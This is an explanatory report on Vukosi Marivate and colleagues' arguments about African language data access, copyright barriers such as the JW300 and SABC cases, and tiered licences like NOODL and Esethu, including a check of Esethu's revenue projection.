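# Vukosi Marivate on African data sovereignty and local data governance

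## Who controls African language data, and why have African researchers been refused it?

Vukosi Marivate is a South African computer scientist who builds software for African languages and writes about who should control the data behind it. He holds a chair in data science at the University of Pretoria, sponsored by the bank Absa, and is a co-founder of Lelapa AI, a start-up whose focus the university's *Beyond the symbols* describes as AI for Africans by Africans. He also co-founded the Masakhane Research Foundation, a network of more than 2,000 researchers who work on African languages. He sometimes lists both the university and the company as affiliations, as in a paper on South African word lists (Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues, 2025). He therefore writes about data licensing partly as the co-founder of a company that could gain or lose by the rules.

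Marivate wants African researchers to have easier access to language data, meaning the text, recordings and transcripts used to study a language or train software to process it. He also wants the communities that supply the data to have a say in its use and a share of the benefits. This second demand is part of data sovereignty, the wider claim that a people or community should decide how others collect, use and share data from and about it. He has developed much of this position with Chijioke Okorie, a lawyer who leads the Data Science Law Lab at his university, and most of the detailed legal reasoning is Okorie's.

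Translation programs, speech recognisers and chatbots all learn from examples. Developers gather text or recordings, convert them into a machine-readable form, label them (marking which words are names, for instance) and train a model on the result. English has many examples. The news site Quartz pointed to 1.8 million tagged articles from the New York Times and 800,000 stories from Reuters. For Setswana and Sepedi, two of South Africa's official languages, it suggested that a developer's best option might be a few hundred news headlines that Marivate and his collaborators had collected.

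### From a speaker to a product

If a researcher records a Sepedi speaker reading sentences aloud for a university project, the recording is a copyright work, and whoever made it owns it. Melissa Omino, a lawyer who heads the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summed up the position this way in *The NOODL license*, a February 2025 talk.

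Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, note that voice data can count as personal information, so a speaker may have privacy rights over the contents of a database while somebody else owns the copyright in the database itself. Those privacy rights protect the person whose voice it is but give other Sepedi speakers no say.

Next the researcher transcribes the recording, labels it and adds it to thousands of others. In *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, Okorie (2025) concludes that the labelled dataset may have its own copyright as a compilation. South African courts require only some independent thought and effort, a standard often called "sweat of the brow". The researcher who compiled the dataset is its author and normally its first owner, although the statute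 makes exceptions for work done for an employer or on commission.

The dataset is then released, often on terms a funder chose. Omino said that many funding agreements require dataset creators to give up all their rights. A company with more engineers and computing power can train a speech recogniser on the recordings and sell it, and the speaker has no copyright claim against the company.

The community that speaks Sepedi and keeps it alive is not an owner anywhere in this chain. Copyright protects an original work that somebody authored and fixed in a material form, and nobody authored Sepedi. A person who doesn't speak the language can own a recording of it or a book in it, and speaking it gives no one title to either.

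Owners who want to share a dataset usually pick an open licence, a standard public permission that lets anyone use and share the work on stated terms. Most of those in question come from the organisation Creative Commons:

- CC0 is a tool by which a rights holder gives up copyright and database rights as far as the law allows. Users need not even credit the source.
- CC BY allows any use, including commercial use, if the user credits the creators.
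- A share-alike condition requires anyone who adapts the work to release the new version under the same terms. Added to CC BY, it gives the licence known as CC BY-SA.
- A non-commercial condition bars commercial use without separate permission.

These tools depend on there being a right to license. Okorie points out that creators may struggle to control a dataset through copyright if it lacks the originality that copyright requires. Okorie and Marivate also argue that open release can leave the communities behind the data worse off, but the first difficulty for African researchers was getting any data.

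### The JW300 case

Machine translation works best with parallel text, in which each sentence is paired with its translation in another language. Religious publishers have a great deal of it. Kathleen Siminyu, an AI researcher at Masakhane, told Teresa Hackett that the Bible is appealing because it has been translated into many African languages and its chapters and verses already line up. Hackett was reporting on a 2023 conference in South Africa for the library organisation Electronic Information for Libraries.

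In 2019 Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić released JW300, a corpus they built from texts published by the Jehovah's Witnesses. Okorie counts 343 languages in it, and Hackett gives an average of 100,000 parallel sentences per language. Young developers across the continent could choose a language and start work. Masakhane used the corpus to build 45 translation models from English into 32 African languages. According to Quartz, Marivate's early work on Setswana and Sepedi also drew on Jehovah's Witness translations, along with the South African constitution and a few thousand Wikipedia pages.

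The account of what happened next comes mainly from Siminyu and Omino, through Hackett's report and Omino's later talk. As the project grew, Masakhane asked CIPIT for legal advice. The work was already well under way, and Omino said the group "thought about copyright after text data mining". Text and data mining means using software to copy and analyse large amounts of material. CIPIT found that the copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website expressly excluded it. CIPIT then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the organisation declined. Siminyu called the answer "a blatant no", despite a plea and a demonstration of what the research had achieved. Neither Hackett nor Omino gives the organisation's reasons.

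Masakhane's members found the result hard to accept. Omino recalled them asking how an American organisation could own the copyright in texts in languages from all over Africa, and recalled telling them that this was how the law worked.

The notice alone did not settle whether the mining was unlawful because, as Omino told the conference, the answer depends on the country. A researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use, a defence that lets courts excuse copying they consider fair. Kenya has a narrower exception, and Hackett says Ghana has none. Masakhane worked across all these countries and had no single law to rely on, so it stopped using the corpus, though the models it had already trained still exist.

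Okorie and Marivate write that the copyright holder decided to remove the dataset from the public domain, which suggests a withdrawal, while Hackett and Omino describe users who gave it up after a refusal. Hackett and Omino's account is more detailed and comes from people who handled the matter, and the texts were under copyright all along. In both accounts, African researchers lost one of the few large sources they had. Masakhane turned to collecting its own data from speakers, which is much more expensive, and the experience eventually led to NOODL, a licence with different terms for different users.

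### Asking the public broadcaster

The South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) has more reason to share its data with South African researchers than a foreign religious publisher, which has no particular obligation to them. The SABC is a public body with a legal duty to broadcast local content, and its archive holds decades of news in the country's official languages. "We think this is a public good," Marivate told Quartz, arguing that access would let researchers build tools to make much more information accessible.

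Marivate's research group, Data Science for Social Impact, spent several years before 2023 asking the SABC for permission to use text, audio and video from its news website. The group wanted to train models that sort news by topic, translate it, and pick out names and parts of speech. In the meantime, the researchers used headlines from the SABC's Facebook page to build a tool that sorted stories into categories such as sports and politics.

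At the 2023 conference, a former board member who was serving when Marivate approached the SABC suggested why the broadcaster had hesitated. In the remarks, which Okorie quotes, the board member said that the SABC drew about 80% of its income from commercial sources and only 3% from the state, so staff might worry about losing revenue and getting into trouble if they gave the archive away. The board member was guessing at colleagues' motives, but Okorie and Marivate report a similar response: the data might have commercial value once it had trained a model, so the researchers needed to arrange a licence first.

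In April 2023 the group sent the SABC a written research proposal. According to the group, the SABC then said it was willing to grant a royalty-free licence for the project, which the researchers could not pass on to others. The SABC would keep its rights in the news content. It would also own any translations made with the new tools, and any annotated datasets that looked as if they could be commercialised. But the proposal had promised to release the data and models under a permissive licence for other researchers to use, and the group probably could not have kept that promise on the SABC's terms. The offer removed money as an obstacle but left a disagreement over who would own what the researchers made.

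Researchers can also use text that the government publishes. The Vuk'uzenzele South African Multilingual Corpus takes its material from a government magazine, and Marivate discussed the corpus in *Thoughts on dealing with data access and data use*, an episode of the podcast Lanfrica Talks. Material that officials have published can still be hard to use, even with permission. Marivate and colleagues found that government and academic lists of technical terms in South Africa's languages were useless for computational research because they were scattered and in formats that machines cannot read.

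### What Marivate asks for, and the legal case behind it

Marivate set out his view of public bodies in a 2021 book chapter, *Why African natural language processing now*. (Natural language processing, or NLP, is the field that builds software to handle human language.) Okorie draws on the chapter to argue that usable African datasets are scarce, that public broadcasters could be a major source of them, and that public money should help pay for collecting and labelling more. Coundouriotis (2023), in *Augmenting the Data*, reports a talk in which Marivate compared the shortage to a debt that grows the longer it goes unpaid.

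In his other talks that year, he linked data access to providing public information. The programme for American University's *A Right to Research in Africa* listed him to discuss how language software could bring accurate information to underserved communities, and what happens when researchers try to translate news sites and government information. His seminar *NLP and TDM in Africa* (2023) covered why data access matters for translating public interest information. Both events were part of a campaign for a "right to research", the idea that states must leave room in copyright law for researchers to copy and analyse protected works.

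In their joint article, Marivate and Okorie write that copyright and privacy law may need reform, or that a special statute may be necessary. They expect legislation to be slow, however, and see more immediate benefit in contracts and adapted licences.

Okorie goes further in the 2025 article and argues that researchers at public research institutions do not need a copyright licence to train language models on material that public bodies hold. The argument starts from "fair dealing" in South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978. Unlike fair use, fair dealing protects only a closed list of purposes, which includes research, and the copying must also be fair. No South African court has interpreted "research" in this setting, so Okorie cites the Supreme Court of Canada, which read the word broadly enough to cover lawyers who look up cases for paying clients. South African judges may find Canadian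 rulings persuasive but do not have to follow them.

According to Okorie, the Act's research purpose covers written works and broadcasts, while the purposes listed for sound recordings and films are criticism, review and news reporting. Speech researchers who wanted both the transcripts and the audio from a news site might therefore have a stronger legal case for using the transcripts than the audio.

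### The case for the rights holders

The SABC has a reasonable argument for caution. An archive that cost money to make may bring in money later, and an owner who gives it away cannot easily take it back. Okorie and Marivate partly agree. They accept that some holders of language data will want a licence that leaves room for commercial use, and they doubt that a non-commercial condition is effective, because data is hard to trace once it has gone into a model.

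Authors and publishers have raised a broader objection to South Africa's plan to replace fair dealing with fair use. Tomaselli and Pieterse (2023), in *Copyright Amendment Bill*, argue that the reform serves technology companies that want to mine data in the name of users' rights. They object mainly to the phrase "such as", which turns a closed list of permitted purposes into a set of examples. An author who objected to a new use would have to go to court to find out whether it was fair, and few South African authors or local publishers could afford to. Tomaselli and Pieterse also warn that free educational copying would make authors and publishers pay for something the state should fund.

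Much of this concerns textbooks, which have a market, whereas decades-old news bulletins in Sepedi mostly do not. The point about technology companies is stronger. A general exception wide enough to help a university in Pretoria could also help a large foreign developer, unless a court found the commercial use unfair, and Marivate himself worries about outsiders who profit from African data. Supporters of the reform reply that the bill would also give creators a right to royalties and more control over commissioned work, as Currie, Webber and colleagues (2025) stress in *Copyright Reforms are Constitutional*, a submission to the Constitutional Court for the campaign group ReCreate.

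### Where South Africa's reform stands

Parliament first passed the Copyright Amendment Bill in March 2019. President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back in 2020 because he doubted that it was constitutional. Parliament returned a revised version in February 2024, and he referred it to the Constitutional Court.

On 26 June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld the fair use clause against the president's objections, according to its *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). The judges found that the clause was not vague and that its limits on owners' property were justified. They also upheld exceptions for libraries and archives. By eight to one they struck down five subsections on educational copying, which the majority said went further than the right to education required and ignored publishers' legitimate market. This part of the ruling supports Tomaselli and Pieterse's fears for textbooks. People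 can still challenge the clauses again once they are in force and have had practical effects.

Fair use would give a project like Marivate's a better legal argument but little certainty. The clause lists research as an example, but a judge would still have to weigh each use on its facts, and Thomas (2026) notes in *A decade in the making* that South African courts have virtually no precedents of their own. Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark But Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) points out that the bill also does not address generative AI.

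Parliament must now deal with the rejected subsections. The bill was still not law on 20 October 2026, when Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that the trade minister was waiting for it before joining a treaty on books for blind readers. The music rights body SAMRO (2026) has reminded its members that the judgment does not change the current rules. The Act of 1978 still applies to researchers who ask the SABC for its archive.

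## Why does Marivate say that open licences can work against the communities that supply data?

The Jehovah's Witnesses and the SABC kept control of their texts and recordings, which left African researchers without them. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published an article by Okorie and Marivate about the opposite case, in which people give their language data away. Both want data to circulate, but they object that standard open licences give everybody the same permission, which can leave the people who supplied the data with no say over its use and no share in what others make from it.

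### One permission for everybody

Okorie and Marivate begin with what openness achieved. Their examples are Masakhane; Ghana NLP, which builds tools for Ghanaian languages; and KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan language data that three universities started in 2021. These groups had little money, so they pooled people, code and data. By 2024, people had downloaded KenCorpus more than 500,000 times, and Ghana NLP's translation app had thousands of users.

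International efforts to include Africa in AI often come with an expectation that African data will be open. This suits the data's users, who can then sidestep copyright and privacy questions. Marivate and his co-authors use two sayings to express their unease. The Igbo *wete wete ka nma n'akpa onye ozo* means roughly that "bring this, bring that" is an easy request when the things come out of somebody else's bag, which fits those who call for open data without supplying any. The Setswana *pelo e senang phufa, selo e a be e se sa yona* means that people easily misuse or neglect property that isn't theirs, which fits careless users of the data.

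The suppliers also want different things. Researchers mostly want to copy and adapt data freely and to get credit for their own. A broadcaster may want to keep the option of earning money from its archive. Community members may object when someone builds a product from their language and sells it on terms that shut them out. Okorie and Marivate argue that the existing licences do not account for these differences, and that a shortage of data is a poor reason to adopt them anyway. They invoke the "inventor's paradox", the idea that a large problem can be easier to solve than a narrow one inside it. Here, access to data is the narrow problem within the larger one of how a language develops.

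The same permission is also worth more to people who have the resources to use it. An Acholi speaker in northern Uganda and a company with thousands of specialised chips may both legally train a model on a CC0 dataset, but only the company is likely to do it. The 2024 article is mainly about people's interests and their power to decide. Marivate makes the point about resources more clearly in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), where he writes that "resource-rich institutions" reap the benefits of large models while poorly paid workers elsewhere label the data.

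Okorie and Marivate cite the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition and Others* (2022) as a legal parallel. Under the Copyright Act, anyone who wanted to convert a published book into a format that blind people could read needed the copyright owner's permission, so books in these formats were scarce. The court held that applying this rule to everyone alike discriminated unfairly against people with visual disabilities. It said that the state must sometimes treat people identically and sometimes give some of them "different or more favourable treatment". For example, a person in a wheelchair needs a ramp to get into a public clinic.

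By analogy with the ruling, identical licence terms can be unfair to parties in very different positions. But the ruling doesn't establish this for data. It concerned disability and the duties of the state, and it loosened copyright owners' control, whereas Okorie and Marivate want terms that could give data suppliers more control.

### Free recordings and a product for sale

Okorie and Marivate's main example is MakerereNLP, a project to build open text and speech datasets for languages of Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. They say that people recorded some of the speech without pay, and that the datasets carried a CC BY-SA licence. The licence would allow a company to train a speech recogniser on the recordings and sell it, including to the people who recorded them. They present this as a possibility and name no company that has done it.

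In *Building Text and Speech Benchmark Datasets and Models*, the project team (Nakatumba-Nabende, Babirye and colleagues, 2024) explains that it collected Luganda and Swahili speech through Common Voice, a platform run by the software organisation Mozilla. Common Voice publishes its data under CC0. Share-alike terms may have covered other parts of the project, but a company that took the recordings from Common Voice would not have to share its work under the same terms or credit anyone.

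Some contributors were also compensated. Those who recorded Luganda received weekly internet bundles, and each month the team gave cash to the top three voice contributors and to the leading validators and organisers. These rewards paid people for taking part but gave them no claim on later sales, so Okorie and Marivate's basic point still holds.

Suppose a company wants such recordings for a speech recogniser that it plans to sell. Its position depends on the licence:

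| Licence terms | What the company could do | Okorie and Marivate's objection |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Sell the product and credit nobody | Contributors may lose any part in decisions about later uses |
| Attribution (CC BY) | Sell the product if it credits the creators | Revealing where data came from may raise privacy problems |
| Share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Sell the product, but release any adapted dataset on the same terms | Speakers may have to pay for the product, while companies may decide not to invest |
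| Non-commercial (CC BY-NC) | Sell the product only with separate permission | Owners may be unable to trace their data once it is in a model |

None of these terms requires users to give anything back to the speakers. A non-commercial condition comes closest, because the owner can charge for permission to use the data commercially, but the owner is usually whoever made the dataset. The condition would also restrict African developers who need income, such as Ghana NLP, which charges for commercial access to some of its tools.

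Okorie and Marivate also say that commercial pressure makes every restrictive term unworkable, so the only choice is a licence with no restrictions. This claim seems too strong. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues recommend CC BY as a fair arrangement for people who have written storybooks or radio scripts, because it credits them and still allows wide use.

### Have foreign companies taken data without return?

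The argument so far concerns what licences allow and who is best placed to take advantage of them. Whether companies have in fact taken value from African datasets while giving communities little say, credit or return is a separate question. Documenting a case would require a named dataset, evidence that a particular company used it, and some record of what the company gained and gave back.

Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, come nearest. They write that developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on community datasets such as MasakhaNER, in which Masakhane's members labelled names in African-language text. They say that people can then reach what the models have learned only through commercial services. Their complaint is plausible and they name a specific dataset, but they don't identify a company.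 The word "only" is also too strong, because some developers release models that anyone can download.

Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021) offer more general evidence in *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*. They interviewed ten African data experts and turned the recurring problems into stories about fictional characters. They argue that communities whose data others share gain less than those who collect the data and own the infrastructure. Using fictional characters protected the interviewees' privacy, but it means the stories are not evidence of what any particular company did.

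Some of Marivate's colleagues make similar charges. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that interest in African languages had grown because a market was opening, and asked whether the people providing the data were also building the technology. In *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, Gloria Emezue of the language-data group Lanafrica compares the usual way of collecting data to mining. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) reports that a panel of African experts discussed whether CC0 might inadvertently encourage extraction.

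Neither these works nor Okorie and Marivate name a company that took an African community's dataset and gave nothing back. Such companies may well exist. CC0, the licence that worries critics most, also leaves the least evidence, because it lets developers use data without mentioning it. Without named cases, this literature can't show how common the practice is or how much money communities have lost.

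Local researchers did benefit from one foreign company's use of Common Voice. Facebook trained a speech model called XLS-R on 436,000 hours of recordings in 128 languages, including recordings from Common Voice, and released it for others to use. The Makerere team adapted it with 113 hours of Luganda. The adapted model got about 12% of words wrong in testing, compared with 23% for a model the team had adapted from English, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used somewhat different data. Local researchers have also reused the recordings directly. Katumba and colleagues (2025), in *A curated crowdsourced dataset of Luganda and Swahili speech for text-to-speech synthesis*, selected clips from Common Voice to help developers build synthetic voices.

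The speakers had no say in Facebook's use of Common Voice, and researchers were the first to benefit. Foreign companies have also given something back, though to a university laboratory rather than to the speakers. In his 2026 work, Marivate acknowledges gifts from Google.org, OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA.

### The 2026 argument about labour

Marivate's preprint of May 2026 extends the argument from data to the people who check what models produce. In what he calls the "annotation scarcity paradox", developers can build and enlarge language models much faster than communities can supply people qualified to judge them. A program could score an older system that sorted news by topic, because its answers were either right or wrong. But a chatbot's reply in Tshivenda might be grammatical yet false or offensive, and only someone who knows the language and its culture well can tell.

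For many languages, such people are very scarce. Marivate counts 2,144 languages in Africa. At least 150 have some speech recognition, one major set of tests covers 64, and a language model built for the region supports 20. He writes that communities do demanding annotation work, often without adequate pay or credit and with no control over the resulting models.

This makes extraction a scientific problem as well as an unfair one. If too few people can judge a model, or those who can are no longer willing to help, researchers may report progress that speakers would not recognise. Marivate wants dataset creators to publish who annotated the data and what the annotators earned. He also proposes community-owned infrastructure, which commercial users might help to fund through revenue-sharing agreements. He lists the NOODL and Esethu licences among the attempts to give communities more control.

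The preprint is a narrative review. Marivate chose works he considered representative and says that he took part in the events he describes. He sets out a mechanism and supports it with examples, but he does not measure how often annotators go unpaid or how many evaluations fail for lack of annotators.

It also uses the phrase "language data flaring", which refers to waste rather than extraction. Oil producers flare natural gas when they burn it off instead of using it. African texts and recordings are similarly wasted when they sit in physical archives or in formats that software cannot use. Marivate credits the phrase to Ife Adebara's 2025 policy brief *AI and Language Data Flaring in Africa*, which data.org's *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages* lists as a publication of the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

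Adebara appears to have coined the longer phrase, but the comparison with wasted gas is older than the brief. *Data Flaring* (Odoje, 2022) had already applied it to Yoruba. Odoje, a linguist at the University of Ibadan, visited 20 radio stations in Oyo State, Nigeria. The law required all of them to archive their programmes, and 78% broadcast at least ten hours of Yoruba a day. Only 5% (one station, if the figure is exact) agreed to share any of the archive.

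Marivate's research group does not separate waste from extraction in its newsletter *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox*, which describes flaring partly as models harvesting whatever they can. The distinction matters because the remedies for the two problems can conflict. Odoje's archives went to waste because their owners would not release them, so giving owners more control would not have helped.

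Marivate has also stressed the ability to build technology locally. Ndede reports in *Vukosi Marivate Is Giving African Languages a Voice in the AI Revolution* that Marivate wants governments and companies to buy and fund African technology instead of importing or reselling foreign systems. Such spending addresses unequal resources more directly than a licence can, because a dataset is of little use, whatever its licence, to people who cannot afford to train a model on it.

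### Do conditions enclose a commons?

The argument against new licence conditions starts from the shortage of data, which also worries Marivate. Openly licensed datasets form a commons that anyone may use without asking, and each new condition makes part of it harder to use. Abebe and colleagues report that the African Open Science Platform, which South Africa's science department led, called for data to be as open as possible so that researchers in different fields could use it and avoid repeating each other's work.

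Mixed terms also cause practical problems. Common Voice accepts only sentences that are free of copyright restrictions under CC0, so the Makerere team had to build a second recording app for text that came with other conditions. Small markets also give companies little reason to negotiate. About 1.6 million people speak Lumasaba, one of the Ugandan languages in the project. A developer who must agree a fee before building a Lumasaba speech recogniser may not build one, and speakers might reasonably prefer a paid product to none.

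Marivate himself is impatient for products. His *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers* again compares delay to a growing debt and calls for tools that local developers can build into their applications. He has also benefited from openness. TextAugment, a program that he and Tshephisho Sefara built to create extra training text, had more than 286,000 downloads by mid-2026, Ndede reports, and researchers have used it for languages as distant as Uzbek. But Marivate and Sefara were giving away their own code, whereas dataset creators who release recordings are giving away other people's voices.

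Okorie and Marivate reply that they want to change how openness is practised, not to discredit it. They want the various data suppliers to keep some power to decide. What each supplier should get in return would depend on the case, and might be money, a social benefit or simply acknowledgement.

Their reply is stronger for data that nobody has collected yet than for text already online. A speech dataset needs hundreds of people who are willing to be recorded. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues found it hard to explain to communities what they would gain, and noted that open release can limit tangible benefits such as recognition. Abebe and colleagues cite a survey in which only 19.4% of South African researchers said they shared their research data, with misuse among the reasons for not sharing. Chair has met older speakers who refuse to have their language digitised. Better terms might persuade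 some of these people to contribute, which would enlarge the commons. Okorie and Marivate give no evidence of how many people would accept such terms, or of how many companies would reject them.

In the 2026 preprint, Marivate acknowledges that criticism of extraction such as his own can cause "research paralysis", in which researchers avoid African languages because the ethics seem too difficult. He advises them to keep working on these languages, and to build one carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs rather than feel pressured to scrape millions of unchecked words for a place on a global leaderboard.

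## How would licences with different terms for different users work?

The terms of a tiered licence depend on who the user is or where they are based. Marivate has contributed to two such licences. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), released in September 2024, requires users in rich countries to give something back before they use a dataset. The Esethu License, which followed in early 2025, charges non-African companies a fee and puts the money into more data. Both respond to the complaint that uniform terms favour whoever has the most computing power.

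Parts of the idea are older than NOODL and Esethu. Creative Commons once had a licence, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as *Developing Nations 2.0*, that allowed free use only in countries outside the World Bank's high-income group. In New Zealand, the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, to keep control of its language data. Tarkowski (2026) calls it an important precursor in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, and Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) say in *The Esethu Framework* that it inspired their licence. Under the Māori licence, users need permission, which the custodians can refuse. NOODL and Esethu also aim to return benefits to the community, but they let many people use the data without asking permission.

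### What NOODL requires

NOODL's terms depend on the user's country. It defines a developing country as any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income. According to CIPIT's section-by-section summary, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, the more favourable terms apply to people and organisations that are both citizens and residents of a developing country. They may copy, adapt and share the dataset within the developing world without paying, but they must credit its creators and release adapted versions under the same or compatible terms. They must also check where the recipient is before sending data to a high-income country.

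Everyone else must pay or provide some other benefit before using the data. CIPIT mentions no exception for research, so a university in Boston that wanted to study Dholuo vowels would have to pay or provide a benefit, just as a company would.

Under NOODL, the dataset provider decides what the benefit is. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, suggest money, access to computers or staff, or an equal part in whatever is built next. They expect the community that shares the dataset to choose. But the provider is whoever grants the licence, which could be a university or a company, and Tarkowski found that the licence sets out no process for community decisions. According to Digital Watch, Omino distinguishes the communities that preserve a language from those that create datasets, and the provider may belong to neither.

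A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but can get it back by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country stops qualifying as developing, its users lose the licence too, though they have five years to comply before they become liable.

NOODL has two tiers of users, those in or from developing countries and those from elsewhere. Some summaries list three tiers because Okorie and Omino call the licence "tripartite", but they are counting its three parties, which include the dataset's owner. Africa is not a separate tier, so a Brazilian and a Kenyan get the same terms.

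A more serious disagreement is about whether African companies can sell what they make. Okorie and Omino write that users from developing countries may use a dataset commercially only outside those countries, so they "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". A Nairobi start-up could sell a Dholuo speech recogniser in London but not in Kisumu, which seems to conflict with the licence's aim of helping African developers.

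CIPIT repeats this rule, but its footnote cites an explainer from Okorie's law lab rather than the licence. Tarkowski found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, and Rajab and colleagues also read NOODL as permitting such use. If they are right, the start-up can probably sell at home, because users generally agree to a licence's terms, not to its designers' later descriptions of them. A careful company would still ask the provider to confirm this in writing.

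### Marivate's part in NOODL

Okorie was the principal investigator on the project that produced NOODL, and Omino was co-investigator. They describe themselves as its developers, working with other researchers, and thank Marivate for his input. CIPIT's *NOODL* names his research group, CIPIT and Okorie's law lab as the three groups that worked on the drafting. Rajab and colleagues, who include Marivate, cite him as the last of the licence's six authors. He therefore contributed to NOODL, but Okorie and Omino, both lawyers, led the work, and their published arguments for it are their own.

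In *It's the NOODL License*, Okorie (2025) traces the licence to long discussions with African language researchers, funders and legal scholars. The designers launched it on 6 September 2024 in Dakar, at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers. Mozilla and Meta helped to fund the law lab's work. Meta would owe a benefit if it used a NOODL dataset.

### The first Dholuo dataset

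CIPIT calls the group at Maseno University in western Kenya the first community to put NOODL into practice. The resulting dataset, Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), contains 51 hours of spoken Dholuo, a language with up to 5 million speakers. In October and November 2025, 59 people read sentences aloud into their smartphones, and the centre released the recordings on 20 December. Lilian Wanzare led the work, which included workshops on how to share the data. Tarkowski reports that the participants themselves chose NOODL.

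They were, however, already part of a pilot for new licences. Maseno University says that a project with the Mozilla Foundation had chosen the Dholuo community to help create and test a "community-centered license". CIPIT, which had helped to write NOODL, then advised the participants on their options. Speakers will evidently accept such terms when somebody explains them, though it is harder to tell whether they would have asked for them.

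The dataset's web page also departs from the licence. NOODL makes the benefit a condition of use, but the page requires no specific benefit and only encourages users from developed countries to form partnerships, which might bring language apps, jobs or scholarships. A US company that read both could reasonably wonder whether it owed anything. The page also forbids anyone to reshare the dataset, although NOODL lets users in developing countries pass it on to each other.

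A company that finds this licensing too much trouble can use other recordings. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although reviewers have validated only 30 hours. The Maseno group can't put conditions on those recordings, so its bargaining power depends on how much better or more varied its own recordings are.

### How the Esethu License works

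Marivate's company, Lelapa AI, created the Esethu License with his research group and Way With Words, a transcription company, according to Lelapa AI's *A Global First*. Marivate co-wrote the paper that sets out the licence with 14 others, but is not one of the five credited as equal lead contributors.

Researchers can use an Esethu dataset under CC BY-NC-SA, which combines the attribution, non-commercial and share-alike conditions. Anyone who wants to use it commercially must request a separate licence from the data partner, the company that administers the dataset. African entities must request one too, but they pay no fee.

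Rajab and colleagues found it difficult to decide which companies were African, and settled on two tests. A company qualifies if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates outside Africa but its largest shareholding is African. Elsewhere in the paper, the second test requires majority African ownership, which is stricter. A firm whose largest block of shares, say 40%, was African-owned would pass only the looser version. The first test does not depend on ownership, so an American company's subsidiary headquartered in Nairobi might qualify. Organisations abroad with clear ties to Africa can ask for a waiver.

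The first dataset under the licence is the Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD). Four women and four men read articles from the government magazine aloud for a total of 10 hours. The team used the recordings to adapt a speech model from Meta, and the model's share of wrong words fell from 35.6% to 31%. The recordings seem useful, though the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people.

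The published extracts from the commercial agreement describe a contract between two unnamed parties, apparently Lelapa AI and Way With Words. "Party A" receives all the proceeds and must spend them on further datasets in isiXhosa, or in another African language that both parties agree on. This is a firmer commitment than NOODL's, which leaves the provider to decide what to ask for and what to do with it.

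The speakers have much less power. Rajab and colleagues say that ownership stays with native-speaking communities, and their diagram includes community representatives who ensure that benefits are fairly distributed. But the speakers irrevocably assign their data to the dataset's creators. They were paid a market rate, keep moral rights, and can use privacy law to request corrections or limits on use. No published clause gives them a vote on who gets a commercial licence, what it costs or which language comes next. The fees may fund paid work for future speakers, but the original eight have no stated claim on the money.

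### Four users under three licences

The table compares what four kinds of user could do with the same recordings.

| User | CC BY | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi start-up | Any use, with credit | Free use, with limits on sharing outside developing countries; accounts conflict on sales at home | Free research; commercial use on request, with no fee |
| Brazilian university | Any use, with credit | Free use, with the same limits on sharing | Free non-commercial research |
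| Chinese AI company | Any use, with credit | Free use on the same terms, unless the World Bank classes China as high-income | Free non-commercial research; a fee for commercial use |
| US AI company | Any use, with credit | Must first provide the benefit that the provider sets | Free non-commercial research; a fee for commercial use |

NOODL's terms depend only on where users come from, while Esethu's also depend on what they want to do. A university in the United States would therefore owe a benefit under NOODL but could do its research for free under Esethu. A Brazilian start-up with a product to sell would pay less under NOODL.

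China is the most awkward case. Tarkowski criticised NOODL in April 2026 because its benefit clause did not apply there, even though China has some of the world's largest AI companies. China has been just below the World Bank's high-income line, but the bank revises its income classes every July, so a provider would need to check the current list. Even if China moves above the line, the five-year grace period would protect companies that already hold a licence.

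People at Lelapa AI had raised a similar objection during the consultation on NOODL. They argued for distinguishing between Africa and the rest of the world, because power also differs greatly within the developing world. Esethu makes that distinction. This also suits Lelapa AI, since African companies get free commercial access to data that their foreign competitors must pay for. Others suggested different terms for different sectors, such as health. Okorie and Omino reply that geography is only one option and that a sector-based licence may sometimes be better, but they do not explain why a rich Chinese company should get the same terms as a student in Kisumu.

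### Could the fees pay for 893 hours?

Esethu is meant to let a dataset fund its own growth. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand ViXSD from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost to create and rises by 20% each quarter.

These assumptions produce far less money than the projection needs. Monthly revenue would be 1% of the original cost in the first quarter, then 1.2%, 1.44% and 1.728% in the following quarters. The total for the year is 3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%), or about 16% of the original cost. If the original cost paid for 10 hours, 16% would buy about 1.6 more at the same price, so the dataset would end the year with fewer than 12 hours.

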